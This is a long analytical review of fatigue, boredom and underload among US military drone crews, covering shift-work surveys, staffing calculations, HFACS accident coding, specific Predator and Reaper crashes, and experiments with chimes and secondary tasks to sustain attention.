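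Reaction times slowed most on night shifts. According to the study's regression equation, someone who starts with a reaction time of 250 milliseconds will finish a day shift at about 255, an evening shift at 275 and a night shift at 295. The equation assumes equal steps between the three shifts, so the evening figure is only approximate. A 45-millisecond delay would not matter on a surveillance flight, but it is a sign that the person is less ready to respond.

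The pilots also flew a 90-second manoeuvre in a Predator simulator, descending, turning and speeding up at constant rates. After a shift, their airspeed errors nearly tripled, while their altitude errors fell by 16%. The Predator's display shows how fast altitude and heading are changing, but pilots have to work out the change in airspeed themselves. Thompson and colleagues think this extra mental work made airspeed control more vulnerable to fatigue.

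### Bored people were slow before they started

Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about task-related boredom had slower reactions both before the shift (r = 0.43) and after it (r = 0.42). But they did not slow down more during the shift (r = −0.13), as they should have if boredom at the screen had caused the slowing. With 28 participants, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.5 and 0.25, so a strong effect of this kind is unlikely but a modest one is possible.

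Poor sleep could explain why the same people were both bored and slow to react. The boredom questionnaire includes questions about sleepiness, alertness and concentration, as well as how slowly time seems to pass. Someone who slept badly would therefore get a higher boredom score even on an interesting mission, and would also react slowly before the mission began. Neither participants' ratings of their overall boredom nor their boredom proneness correlated significantly with reaction time at either point.

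### A sleep disorder in half the crew

Shift work sleep disorder is insomnia or excessive sleepiness caused by working hours that overlap with the normal time for sleep. In the 2005 study, 54% of the drone personnel met the survey criteria for it, compared with 7% of crew members on the E-3 Sentry, a crewed radar aircraft. The researchers chose Sentry crews because those crews also had long missions, frequent deployments and many enlisted members.

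The contrast is less dramatic than it looks. The 54% comes from questionnaires, not clinical diagnoses. The researchers also defined an abnormal fatigue score as one more than two standard deviations from the Sentry crews' own average. Few Sentry crew members could meet that definition, so their low rate is partly a result of the method.

The raw scores are better evidence because they don't depend on the cutoff chosen for a disorder. On a ten-question scale of chronic fatigue, drone personnel averaged between 27 and 29 points, depending on their shift, while the Sentry crews averaged 22. The drone personnel also scored higher on emotional exhaustion.

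The drone personnel slept a fairly ordinary amount, averaging 7.2 hours a day by their own logs and 7.1 by wrist monitors. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the sleep was poor. They multiplied each person's hours by one-third for poor sleep, two-thirds for moderate sleep and one for excellent sleep, which reduced the daily average to between 4.4 and 5.6 hours. They compared this with experiments in which people actually slept only 4.5 hours. That comparison is unsound because seven hours of moderate sleep becomes 4.7 only through the weights they chose.

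The wrist monitors provide more direct evidence of poor sleep. Sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed that a person spends asleep, was 71% among people who changed shifts often and 58% among those who changed every three months. But only 19 people had usable recordings, and the two groups had different jobs.

### Tired people who did not watch screens

*A Survey of Fatigue in Selected United States Air Force Shift Worker* (Thompson and Tvaryanas, 2006) compared 31 Predator drone crew members and 26 Predator maintenance workers with 54 Sentry crew members and 61 Sentry maintenance workers. Thompson and Tvaryanas expected more fatigue in the Sentry squadron, among maintenance workers and among people deployed overseas. If quiet screens were the main cause of fatigue, the people who repair drones should instead be less tired than those who fly them.

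The study found more fatigue in the drone squadron, and no significant difference between crews and maintenance workers. This suggests that something about the organisation, such as workload or staffing, was tiring people whether or not they watched video. Monotony may have added to the crews' fatigue, but it can't explain why the maintenance workers were tired too.

Deployment could be another explanation, because all the Predator maintenance workers in the survey were in Iraq, while the Sentry maintenance workers were at a base in Oklahoma. The researchers found no difference between deployed and home-based drone crews, but this is weak evidence that deployment did not matter, because only six of those crew members were deployed and the comparison had about a 9% chance of detecting a difference.

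The amount people slept did not correlate with fatigue in this survey either. Lack of sleep therefore does not fully explain the fatigue, though one rough estimate of average sleep may miss several bad nights in a row.

### A new schedule and the same fatigue

The body clock makes people sleepy at night and wakeful by day, and it adjusts slowly to a new routine. A pilot who moves from days to nights therefore has to work at hours when the body clock still causes sleepiness, and may have to change shifts again before adjusting. In 2005, the Nellis squadron ran three overlapping shifts of eight and a half hours. Pilots changed shifts every one to two weeks, and sensor operators every three months.

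People who changed shifts often tended to report more fatigue, but the difference was not statistically significant. Every pilot changed shifts often and no sensor operator did, so the data can't show whether any difference came from the rotation or from the job.

The squadron later adopted a monthly rotation, with six days on and three off. Pilots had previously worked five days, taken one off, worked another five and taken three off. The new pattern increased their average break from two days to three and reduced the share of days they worked from 71% to 67%. Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues (2008), in *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System*, surveyed 37 pilots and 29 sensor operators in December 2006 to find out whether the change had worked.

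Fatigue was about the same as in the earlier survey. Tvaryanas and colleagues write in their discussion that scores for difficulty concentrating had increased, but their results show no significant difference between the two groups of drone crews on that scale or any other. Crews averaged 10.7 out of 24 on a standard sleepiness questionnaire, just above the level at which specialists become concerned about job performance.

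The average may also combine opposite effects. The monthly rotation was slower than the pilots' old schedule but faster than the sensor operators', so it could have helped one group and harmed the other. Tvaryanas and colleagues did not report the change separately for each job. They also had no comparison squadron that kept its old schedule, so a busier war could have partly offset any benefit.

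About 41% of the crew members said they had a moderate or high chance of dozing off in the ground control station during high boredom. Respondents had to estimate this chance even if they had never been in the situation, so the figure does not show how many had fallen asleep while flying. The researchers had not validated the question. Those who gave the higher answers had about five times the odds of a worrying score on the sleepiness questionnaire, so a quiet mission may be most dangerous for someone who arrives sleepy.

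### Not enough crews to rest the crews

Tvaryanas and colleagues concluded that the main problem was a staff shortage, not the details of the schedule. The squadron had 6.8 crews for each ground control station, but Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force that set the requirement, called for 12.

A short calculation shows why the extra crews matter. If one crew fills each shift, then

crews needed = shifts per day ÷ share of days each crew works.

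Staffing three shifts a day, with crews working six days on and three off, takes 3 ÷ (6/9), or 4.5 crews. The squadron could staff every shift, but it had only 2.3 crews left to cover leave, illness, training, paperwork and relief during the shift. At full strength, it would have had 7.5.

The researchers also simulated four schedules with a computer model that predicts performance from sleep and time of day. Each simulation covered 180 days, with six days on and three off. A monthly rotation did about as well as permanent night shifts, provided the night workers kept sleeping by day on their days off. Rapid rotation did worse, and so did permanent nights if workers went back to sleeping at night on their days off. In the survey, about 40% said they rarely or never kept their working sleep hours on days off.

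In Tvaryanas and colleagues' modelling, rearranging the same number of working days did not improve on the existing schedule. They write that this demonstrated the staffing problem, but they did not simulate a fully staffed squadron with more days off, the obvious test of their explanation. Staffing is still a plausible cause, especially as the maintenance workers were tired too, but the survey doesn't show how much fatigue another five crews would have removed.

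### Why flying-hour limits missed the problem

The Air Force limits how many hours its crews may fly in 30 and 90 days. Every pilot and sensor operator in the 2005 study was within those limits, and none of the study's measures of fatigue rose with flying time. People who had flown more in the previous 30 days reported less fatigue before a shift (r = −0.55). Perhaps the least tired people were the most available to fly, as flying itself probably did not refresh them.

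Flying-hour limits count an hour at four in the morning the same as one at four in the afternoon. If two pilots each fly 50 hours in a month, one always by day and the other on a shift that changes every week, the limits treat them the same even though their sleep differs. The limits also leave out briefings, administrative work and a long drive home.

Crews in a traditional squadron are more likely to rest during their time away from the aircraft than drone crews, who go home between shifts to children, household jobs and families who are awake when the crews need to sleep. A rule based only on flying time doesn't account for this difference.

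### Long nights and 12-hour shifts

Barnes and Matz (1998) compared Army drone operators on flights of eight to ten hours with others on three-hour flights. According to Thompson and colleagues' summary, operators on the longer flights detected and recognised targets less well at night and reacted more slowly, while those on the shorter flights showed no such decline. This suggests that night work does more harm when the shift is long. Tvaryanas and colleagues mention the decline at night but leave out the short flights, which makes the result sound like an effect of darkness or the body clock alone.

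A special operations squadron tried even longer shifts because it did not have enough people to meet demand. Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford (2018), in *U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels*, studied 72 of the squadron's 145 Reaper pilots and sensor operators. Commanders had increased shifts from eight hours to 12, and crews were working five days in a row with two off. By the formula above, filling one seat around the clock on that pattern takes 2.8 crews with 12-hour shifts, compared with 4.2 with eight-hour shifts.

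The researchers asked crew members to rate their own performance at five points in a shift. The scale ran from −3 (their worst) to 3 (their best), with 0 as their usual level.

| Average rating | At the start | After 3 hours | After 6 hours | After 9 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning shift | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| Evening shift | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −1.5 |

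Respondents thought they performed best about three hours into a shift and worse by the sixth hour. These ratings measure perceived performance, not missed targets. A companion table gives 3 as the most common rating at the end of the evening shift, although the average was about −1.5. This seems to be a misprint, possibly a missing minus sign.

More than half of the responses before a mission described moderate to extreme fatigue. Pilots reported being sleepy in 30% of responses before a mission and 48% afterwards. These percentages fit the number of completed forms better than the number of pilots, so some people seem to have been counted more than once. Crews also completed fewer forms after missions than before, and nobody knows whether the most tired members skipped them.

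In interviews, crews said that fatigue was worst on the fourth 12-hour shift in a row. They also noticed it more during lulls, especially on surveillance missions. Important moments brought an "adrenaline rush" that made them feel less tired.

That description fits two explanations. Monotony may have produced passive fatigue in people who were rested. Or the crews may already have been short of sleep, and excitement hid it until the mission went quiet. Crew members reported six hours of sleep or less in about 40% of pre-shift responses, so lost sleep probably played some part.

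Scheiman and colleagues recommended returning to eight-hour shifts and adding staff. Shorter shifts should leave more time to sleep, but the Nellis crews were exhausted on shifts of eight and a half hours. If a squadron shortens its shifts without adding people, its crews may have to work more shifts.

### Too much work and too little to do

Burnout surveys describe drone crews as short of time, but the same crews can also be bored during a watch because their task load is low. A sensor operator may have almost nothing to do for five hours, then have reports to write, training to complete and another shift the next morning, so the working week is still too long.

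Ouma, Chappelle and Salinas (2011), in *Facets of Occupational Burnout Among U.S. Air Force Active Duty*, surveyed 296 active-duty drone operators and 130 from the National Guard and Reserve. They found high emotional exhaustion in 26% of the active-duty group and 14% of the Guard and Reserve group. High cynicism, meaning a distant or indifferent attitude to the job, affected 16% and 7% respectively.

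Similar shares of the two groups, 53% and 52%, blamed shift work for a moderate or large amount of their stress, so shift work is not an obvious reason for the gap in exhaustion. Working hours might be. Only 20% of Guard and Reserve operators reported working 51 hours or more a week. The printed figure for active duty is 57%, but that group's three categories of hours add up to 109%. If the other two are right, the correct figure is about 48%, still more than double the Guard and Reserve share. The groups also differed in age and control over their assignments, among other things, so hours may not explain the whole gap.

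Operators attributed more of their stress to these working conditions than to combat, including watching people die on live video. This is useful evidence of what troubled them most often, but it doesn't show that combat did little harm. A rare strike could affect someone badly even if the schedule bothered them every day. People may also find it easier to tell their employer about bad shifts than about distress after a killing, although the survey was anonymous.

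The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, heard similar complaints in 28 focus groups with 186 drone pilots, sensor operators and intelligence staff. About a third showed signs of burnout, according to *Stress and Dissatisfaction in the Air Force's Remotely Piloted Aircraft Community* (Hardison, Aharoni and colleagues, 2017). Before any discussion, participants wrote down what they liked and disliked about the job. The most common complaints included staffing, location, scheduling and excessive tasks. Boredom was not among the themes that more than 10% of participants raised. Many described the mission as rewarding.

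The focus group results are compatible with the high boredom ratings from 2005, which came from direct questions about boredom. The RAND participants could write about anything, and people can find a job boring but still care more about seeing their children. The difference suggests that commanders who rely on complaints to find underload will hear about other problems first.

Demand had also grown. Hardison and colleagues cite an Air Force figure of more than 900 flying hours a year for Predator and Reaper pilots, compared with 250 for fighter pilots. The Nellis pilots in 2005 had averaged 51 hours in 30 days, a rate of about 625 a year. Yet the Air Force had filled only about 80% of its authorised drone pilot positions.

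Some participants suggested stationing crews in places such as Hawaii or Guam, so that crews in different time zones could take turns flying during their own daytime. This would remove much of the need for night shifts, but uneventful missions would be just as monotonous. If crews on such a rota slept well but still slowed down on quiet missions, that would be good evidence that monotony matters separately from the body clock.

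### Telling the causes apart

Surveys can show that crews are tired, but asking people how tired they feel can't separate the likely causes, most of which occur together. A night surveillance shift may be quiet, follow poor sleep and take place when the body clock favours sleep. If a missile strike interrupts the shift, the crew has combat stress too.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it | Closest existing evidence |
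|---|---|---|
| Monotony | The same rested crew on quiet and busy missions at the same hour | Interviews by Scheiman and colleagues about fatigue in lulls |
| Lost sleep | The same crew on similar missions after good and bad sleep | Thompson and colleagues' sleep logs and wrist monitors |
| Body clock | Equally rested crews on similar missions by day and night | Thompson and colleagues' reaction tests, without equal sleep or similar missions |
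| Length of shift | Repeated tests during short and long shifts that cover the same hours | Barnes and Matz's short and long flights |
| Combat stress | Similar shifts with and without a strike, and the days that follow | Operators' opinions in Ouma and colleagues' survey |

Researchers can't control how busy a shift is, but they could follow the same people over many shifts. A crew member who works six days and rests for three works about 20 shifts a month, so 60 volunteers would provide about 1,200 shifts. Wrist monitors could record their sleep, and mission logs could show when they had something to do and whether they fired a weapon. A short reaction test at the beginning, middle and end of each shift would show when their reactions slowed.

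Comparing each person with themselves would control for stable differences between pilots and sensor operators, or between people who are naturally fast and slow. It would also help explain why crews feel sleepy during lulls. If quiet missions slow down people who slept well, monotony itself is harmful, but if they slow down only people who slept badly, the quiet is mainly exposing fatigue that crews brought to work.

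Measuring the effect of a change in staffing or schedules requires a comparison squadron. The Air Force could introduce a new schedule in several squadrons on dates chosen by lottery, while the others keep the old one for a few more months. Tvaryanas and colleagues surveyed one squadron before and after a change, so they couldn't separate the effects of the new schedule from those of everything else that happened that year.

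## How many drone crashes come from inattention or complacency?

Surveys show that many drone crews are bored and tired, but they don't show whether boredom and fatigue cause crashes. Military accident investigators often blame the crew, and sometimes inattention specifically. But a busy pilot can miss a warning as easily as a bored one, and in the best-documented cases the crew was busy. The records therefore don't support an estimate of how many crashes underload causes.

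### How investigators classify a cause

The US military sorts the human causes of accidents with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Kevin Sluss, in *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System 8.0*, traces it to the psychologist James Reason, who argued in 1990 that investigators should look past the operator's last mistake to the conditions that led to it. Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell turned this idea into standard codes for the Navy.

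The current manual, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022), has four levels. The examples in the table describe an invented crash in which a pilot misses a drop in oil pressure and the engine fails.

| Level | What it covers | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | What the operator did or failed to do | The pilot did not check the gauge |
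| Preconditions | The operator's condition, the equipment, the team and training | The pilot was inattentive, or the warning was hard to see |
| Supervision | Decisions within the unit | The squadron scheduled nobody to relieve the pilot |
| Organisational influences | Policy, funding, staffing and purchasing above the unit | The service bought a control station without an audible alarm |

Investigators work out what happened and why, then choose any number of codes and write down the evidence for each. The same crash can therefore count as a case of inattention, poor equipment and understaffing. If 20% of crashes have an inattention code, that doesn't mean inattention alone caused 20% of crashes.

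The manual has no code for underload, boredom or complacency. Several codes could apply to an underloaded pilot, but none is specific to underload.

| Code | Meaning in the manual | Connection with underload |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Not staying ready to act on available information | Boredom is one of several possible causes |
| Fixation | Concentrating on a few cues and missing the rest | None stated |
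| Task saturation | Having more to process than time allows | The opposite problem |
| Distraction | An interruption or misdirection of attention | Possible, if a bored pilot picks up a phone |
| Change blindness | Missing a change that would be easy to see if someone pointed it out | Possible, if hours of quiet lead the pilot to expect no change |
| Overconfidence | Unreasonably overrating a person or machine | Overlaps with complacency |

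Besides boredom, the manual lists self-confidence, over-reliance on automation, long experience, repetitive work and a false sense of security as possible reasons for inattention. Some of these are close to complacency, so a count of inattention codes would include both bored pilots and pilots who trusted the autopilot too much. Counts are also hard to compare over time because version 8.0 merged or renumbered many of the older codes.

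The rules may also encourage investigators to find a mental failing. The manual requires them to cite at least one precondition in the individual for every unsafe act, and Sluss writes that most Air Force reports cannot be submitted without an HFACS code. Inattention is an easy choice because it could describe almost any pilot who missed a reading, but the manual warns investigators that this code rarely belongs in a report without other codes.

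### Human error is a much larger category

Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable analysed 221 US military drone mishaps from 1994 to 2003 and found human causes connected with operations in about 60%. Errors in routine, practised tasks were more common in the Air Force, and rule violations in the Army. The operator's thinking and attention predicted operator error in the Air Force, as did the technology, including displays and controls. Bored pilots or badly designed control stations could produce that pattern.

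The US Federal Aviation Administration's *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (2004) put the share of accidents with human causes between 21% and 68%, depending on the type of aircraft. For most types, electrical or mechanical failure was a more common cause. The review also concluded that an analysis of the controls, displays and procedures could have predicted many of the accidents.

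Robert Nullmeyer, a psychologist working with the Air Force, later attributed 83% of recent Predator mishaps to human error, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Equipment had been the main problem over 1997 to 2006 as a whole. The human share can rise simply because equipment improves. If a fleet has ten crashes from human error and 20 from equipment, the human share is 33%. If equipment crashes fall to two, the share becomes 83% with no change in the crews. Better equipment can't fully explain the increase here, because the magazine said the mishap rate was rising. Nullmeyer's list of problems included "channeled attention", another name for fixation, but also gaps in skill and knowledge and poor coordination between crew members.

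The most useful figure on attention comes from Tvaryanas and Thompson's *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data* (2008), which covers all 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents reported from 1997 to 2005. Crew members were involved in 48 of them. Tvaryanas and Thompson looked for HFACS codes that tended to occur together and found four main patterns. Two of these, covering 57% of the crew-related cases, were consistent with a failure to perceive what was happening.

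That is about 27 cases, or 29% of all 95. Underload would be easiest to overlook in this group, but the 29% is not an estimate of how many cases involved it. Tvaryanas and Thompson traced most mishaps to organisational problems and technology, and a pilot can fail to perceive something because the display shows it badly. The 29% is not a strict upper limit either, because an underloaded pilot could see a problem in time and still choose the wrong response.

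### What the Washington Post found

The Washington Post's 2014 *War zones* used more than 50,000 pages of military records to identify 418 major drone crashes between September 2001 and the end of 2013. Of these, 194 were Class A accidents, which at the time meant that the aircraft was destroyed or the damage came to at least $2 million.

The Post's investigation listed four main safety problems: a limited ability to detect and avoid trouble, pilot error, mechanical defects and unreliable communication links. Kelley and colleagues cite it as emphasising inattention as one of the top contributors to these accidents, but inattention was not on the list. Links failed or dropped out in more than a quarter of the worst crashes. The Post described pilot error as particularly common during landings, which are a busy part of the job.

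The Post reported one finding of "pilot inattention". In August 2010 a Predator took off from Balad air base in Iraq with its stabilising system switched off. Neither the pilot nor the camera operator noticed the bright red warnings on their screens, and the aircraft crashed near the runway. This is poor evidence of underload because the crew was taking off. In at least five cases, pilots forgot to switch on the same system or switched it off by accident. Since several crews made the same mistake, the switch, the warning or the checklist may be at fault.

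Another pilot flew a Predator into a 17,000-foot mountain in Afghanistan despite a warning about high ground. Investigators concluded that the pilot was inexperienced, hurrying to help troops and preoccupied with storm clouds. This was also a failure of attention, but the pilot had too much to think about.

### Most crashes happen in mid-flight

Drone Wars UK's *Accidents Will Happen* (2019) lists 254 crashes of larger military drones from 2009 to 2018, 70% of them American. About 64% happened in mid-flight, 20% during landing and 8% during take-off. Underload might seem to be a cause of the mid-flight crashes, since long flights are mostly quiet.

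However, drones spend most of their time in mid-flight. If a flight lasted 20 hours, including half an hour for take-off and landing together, those two phases would account for 28% of the crashes in 2.5% of the flying time, an hourly rate about 17 times that of mid-flight. The real ratio would be different, because the list includes smaller drones that make shorter flights, but take-off and landing are clearly much more dangerous per hour.

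Many mid-flight crashes also have causes unrelated to the crew, such as broken propellers, engine oil loss, lightning strikes and failed satellite links. Drone Wars UK had some information about the cause for only 56% of the crashes. A crew in mid-flight may also be busy, like the Predator pilot who was hurrying to help troops.

### A stall during a handover

A Reaper crash in Nevada on 7 June 2016 shows how a pilot can miss a warning while working hard on something else. A launch crew took off on a training flight and began handing over the aircraft at 8,500 feet, Air Force Times reported. The new pilot mistook the aircraft's climb to a programmed altitude for a malfunction, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Distracted by Checklist Caused MQ-9 Crash*.

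To turn off the autopilot, the pilot switched to the landing configuration, which also disabled stall protection. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. According to AVweb's *Reaper Spins While Pilot Runs Checklist*, the pilot went on with the handover checklist, leaving the nose 9.5 degrees up and the engine at 30% power. That was too little power for level flight, so the aircraft slowed and stalled.

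The pilot missed the warnings on the display. When the sensor operator pointed out the stall, the pilot increased power instead of lowering the nose, and the aircraft spiralled into the ground.

The U.S. Air Force investigation board blamed the pilot for putting the checklist first and for failing to notice the warnings and recover in time. It also said the crew had lost track of the situation. Under the current manual, the obvious codes would be poor task prioritisation and fixation. But if investigators thought the pilot fixated because there was too much to do, they would have to use task saturation instead. They could also code the pilot's confusion about the autopilot, or a control system that removed stall protection when the pilot took over.

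Underload is an unlikely explanation, because the pilot had only just received the aircraft and was working through a list. Lack of experience is also unlikely, since the pilot had 767 hours on the Reaper and another 451 as an instructor. A remedy for boredom, such as an extra task during cruise, would not have helped, but a simpler handover or a stall warning too prominent to miss might have.

### Eighteen seconds to find the fault

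In February 2024, a Reaper crashed in Africa after its engine's thrust began falling and the pilot made an emergency radio call before working out what was wrong. Investigators recreated the flight in a simulator and found that adjusting the throttle within 18 seconds of taking manual control would probably have prevented the crash, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa*.

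The board considered it reasonable to expect a pilot to analyse the problem and respond in less than 18 seconds. But the investigators already knew that the thrust reading mattered, while the pilot had to pick it out from everything else on the screen. The recreation shows that the aircraft was recoverable, but it doesn't show whether a typical pilot would have recovered it. The Air Force could test this by giving the same readings to qualified pilots who don't know what is coming. If most took longer than 18 seconds, better training or displays would be a more sensible remedy than telling pilots to pay attention.

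One would expect a slow diagnosis from an underloaded pilot, but also from a rushed or poorly trained one. The board also found that distractions on the ground had interfered with the checklists before take-off. To connect the crash with underload, investigators would need to know what the pilot had been doing in the hours before the thrust fell, and whether pilots respond faster after a busier period.

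### Other recent Reaper crashes

Other boards have blamed errors in demanding situations. In January 2023, a Reaper operated by a contractor crashed at an airport in Victorville, California. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* attributed the crash to pilot error that led to a loss of connection with the aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the pilot also missed an abnormal gauge reading, and the sensor operator tried to abort the take-off too late. Because the crew was taking off, the missed reading is weak evidence of a lapse in vigilance.

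In June 2018 a Reaper lost too much height and speed during an emergency landing after an oil leak, and stalled just short of the runway. The U.S. Air Force board blamed the crew for departing from the preferred emergency procedure and said the pilot's lack of assertiveness had contributed. A quiet spell beforehand might make such a sudden emergency harder to handle, but the board's finding concerns how the crew flew the landing, not how quickly it noticed the leak.

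Boards have also cited overconfidence, the finding closest to complacency. Air Force Times (2017) reported on a Reaper crash in Afghanistan in which the pilot was slow to abandon a landing approach. The pilot relied on an "internal clock" and the absence of expected visual references rather than on regular altitude updates. The board concluded that the pilot had overestimated their proficiency and relied too much on past experience. Complacency in the sense used here means misplaced trust in the automation, not in one's own ability.

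A Reaper crashed into the sea in the Middle East in September 2023, and the investigation board blamed an inexperienced pilot's errors and an overbearing supervisor, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*. Two later losses had mechanical causes. One Reaper's engine failed over the Mediterranean in late 2024, and Task & Purpose reported that investigators found no error or negligence by its pilot or sensor operator. Another lost engine power in August 2025 because a wire had chafed inside its fuel control unit, according to the U.S. Air Force report.

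None of these main findings concerned boredom or a long quiet watch. The cases are a small, non-random selection, so they don't show that underload is rare. The Air Force had 87 Class A mishaps with unmanned aircraft in about a decade, according to *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025).

### An inattentive crew may crash for another reason

Even proof that a crew was inattentive just before a crash would not show that inattention caused it. In the MIT drone simulation, volunteers were distracted 44% of the time. If real crews were distracted as often and it had no effect on safety, 44% of crashes would still happen while the crew was distracted. Investigators would examine those crashes, but nobody investigates the far more numerous hours when crews are inattentive and the flight ends safely.

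Accident boards also have to reach a conclusion from incomplete evidence. They name a cause when the evidence makes it more likely than not, which can leave considerable doubt. Counting every such finding as certain makes the totals look more precise than they are.

Slow reactions caused by missing sensory cues can also look like inattention. A pilot on board might feel a vibration or hear the engine change, while a drone pilot may have only a number on a screen. The drone pilot could therefore notice the problem later, even if both watch their instruments equally carefully. An audible alarm would help in that case, but relieving boredom would not.

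### What an estimate would require

To estimate the share of crashes due to underload, researchers need to know how often crews crash late in a quiet watch and how often they crash in otherwise similar flying. If p is the share of crashes that happen late in a quiet watch, and R is the crash rate then divided by the rate in the comparison hours, then

share due to underload = p × (1 − 1/R).

Suppose a fleet has 12 crew-error crashes in 600,000 hours late in quiet watches, and four in 400,000 otherwise comparable hours. The rates are two and one per 100,000 hours, so the ratio R is 2. Three-quarters of the crashes happened late in a quiet watch, but the share due to underload is 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5%. That is six of the 16 crashes, whereas someone who looked only at the accident reports might have blamed underload for all 12.

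Even a million flying hours would leave that estimate uncertain. If the two rates were equal, at least 12 of the 16 crashes would still fall in the quiet hours by chance about one time in six. Including less serious mishaps would add only a little data. The Air Force had 271 drone mishaps of Classes A to C from fiscal 2011 to 2017, or about 39 a year, according to Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011*. Only some would have involved crew error.

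It would be better to study ordinary alerts, such as a dropped link or an abnormal engine reading, which crews usually handle without damage. For each alert, the Air Force could record how long the crew had been on shift, when it last had something to do, and how long it took to make the first correct response. It would also need to record the time of day and the crew's recent sleep, because Thompson and colleagues found that crews reacted more slowly after a shift. The HFACS manual already tells investigators who suspect fatigue to record a person's sleep and activity over the previous 72 hours. It could also tell those who suspect inattention to record how quiet the watch had been.

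In *A Review of US Army Unmanned Aerial Systems Accidents*, Army researchers Kelley, Curry and Feltman (2020) examined 288 accidents from 2010 to 2015, including the type of aircraft, the findings and information about the personnel. Adding how long and how quiet the watch was to reviews like this would be a useful start, though researchers would still need the same information for flights that ended safely.

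Without these data, we can't tell whether underload causes almost no crashes or a substantial part of those now classed as failures of perception. Underload could still be harmful even if it caused almost no crashes, because a sensor operator can miss a man leaving a house without damaging the aircraft or prompting an accident investigation.

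## Does giving operators more to do keep them alert?

If crews lose focus because too little happens, giving them more to do might keep them alert. *Boredom in the Workplace* lists better task design among the possible remedies for boredom, but calls for more work to develop and test these remedies. The experiments so far suggest that extra work helps only under fairly narrow conditions. In one, ten minutes of manual control made people better at noticing when automation failed. In another, a short task worked better when it started at signs of inattention than when it came at random. In two Air Force tests, scheduled extra tasks made no measurable difference.

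"More to do" could mean at least five different things for a crew watching a house.

| Extra work | Example | Why it might help | What it might cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A related second task | Logging every car that passes | Keeps the operator looking at the scene | Uses the same eyes and judgment as the watch |
| An unrelated second task | Answering quiz questions | Breaks the monotony | The operator may be thinking about the quiz when the door opens |
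| Periodic prompts | A chime as a reminder to look | Takes almost no effort | People may ignore it or respond without thinking |
| Functions handed back from automation | Steering by hand for ten minutes | Renews the pilot's contact with the aircraft | Manual errors, and less attention for everything else |
| More vehicles | Watching three houses instead of one | More happens | Two events may coincide, and each house gets less attention |

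All five can cause *interference*, a drop in performance when two tasks need the operator's eyes, hands or thoughts at the same time. An extra task could therefore keep an operator alert all night but still make them miss the event they are watching for.

### Chimes for people who were already watching

In the follow-up to Hart's drone experiment, Mkrtchyan and colleagues used chimes to prompt people to switch attention periodically, as Hart's second-best performer had done. Nine MIT students each did two four-hour sessions on different days, one with chimes and one without. Each session had only six targets to find, three of them hostile.

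Each alert was a set of four short chimes, like a doorbell. The number of alerts rose and fell in a regular cycle over the four hours. The researchers had programmed them in advance, so the chimes sounded regardless of whether the student was already watching or there was anything to do in the mission.

Utilization averaged 14.6% (35 minutes a session), while the mission required only 2.1% (five minutes). The chimes did not significantly change utilization, scores or the share of time the students spent paying attention. Scores looked slightly worse with the chimes, and some students said it was confusing to be prompted to look at a screen they were already watching.

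The students may have been too attentive for the chimes to help. They were distracted only 12% of the time, or about 29 minutes per four-hour session. Even if the chimes had halved that, the students would have been attentive for only about 15 minutes more.

One student may have benefited from the chimes. He was distracted for 31% of the session that had chimes, and he spent less time than anyone else looking only at the interface. He was also the only one whose attention rose and fell significantly with the number of chimes. He scored above the group's average with chimes and below it without them, which Mkrtchyan and colleagues took as a sign that chimes could help distracted people.

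However, his own score was lower with the chimes. He was below average without them and above average with them only because the average fell by more than his score did. The session with chimes was his first, so inexperience may have lowered that score, but the comparison doesn't show that the chimes improved his performance. With nine students, chance alone would also produce at least one significant positive correlation about one time in five.

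Mkrtchyan and colleagues recommended repeating the test with people who struggle to stay attentive, and considering chimes that depend on what the operator or the mission is doing. A chime that sounds only after the operator has looked away for several minutes would not bother someone who is watching.

Requiring a response would not necessarily make a prompt more effective. Train drivers have long had to press a pedal or acknowledge a signal at intervals to show they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) cites research showing that drivers can learn to do this automatically, even when they are no longer properly aware of their surroundings. A drone crew could probably learn to silence a chime in the same way. A question such as "How many cars are in the yard?" would be harder to answer without looking, but it would also take more attention away from the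 door.

### A task that starts when attention slips

Mark St. John and Matthew Risser tried adding work only when people seemed to need it. *A real-time closed-loop system for predicting and counteracting lapses of attention* (Kobus, St. John and Risser, 2008) summarises the US Army-funded project. In a 45-minute test, people looked for a truck symbol that was slightly larger than the others. Whenever they missed one, they either heard a ringtone or had to rearrange three or four spoken digits in their heads.

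Both kinds of interruption, the ringtone and the digit tasks, reduced misses by about 30%. St. John and Risser had expected the digit tasks to work better because they were more engaging. The digit tasks also interfered with detection while people were doing them. Their main advantage was that people found them less frustrating than the ringtone.

The extra work may therefore have contributed nothing beyond the interruption. People may also have worked out that an interruption meant they had just missed a truck. If so, the feedback alone could have reduced the decrement, as it did for Mackworth's observers. A digit task given at a random moment provides no such feedback.

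In an experiment published in 2009, St. John and Risser monitored 18 people's eyes, head movements and brain activity during a 40-minute watch. They started a demanding second task either when the sensors indicated inattention, before the person missed a target, or at random times. People missed 17% fewer targets when the sensors triggered the task than when it started at random, although their detection still declined over the session.

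This result shows that timing matters, but not that the task was better than no task, because the experiment didn't include a no-task condition. If the random tasks had increased misses by about 20%, the well-timed ones would only have brought misses back to the no-task level.

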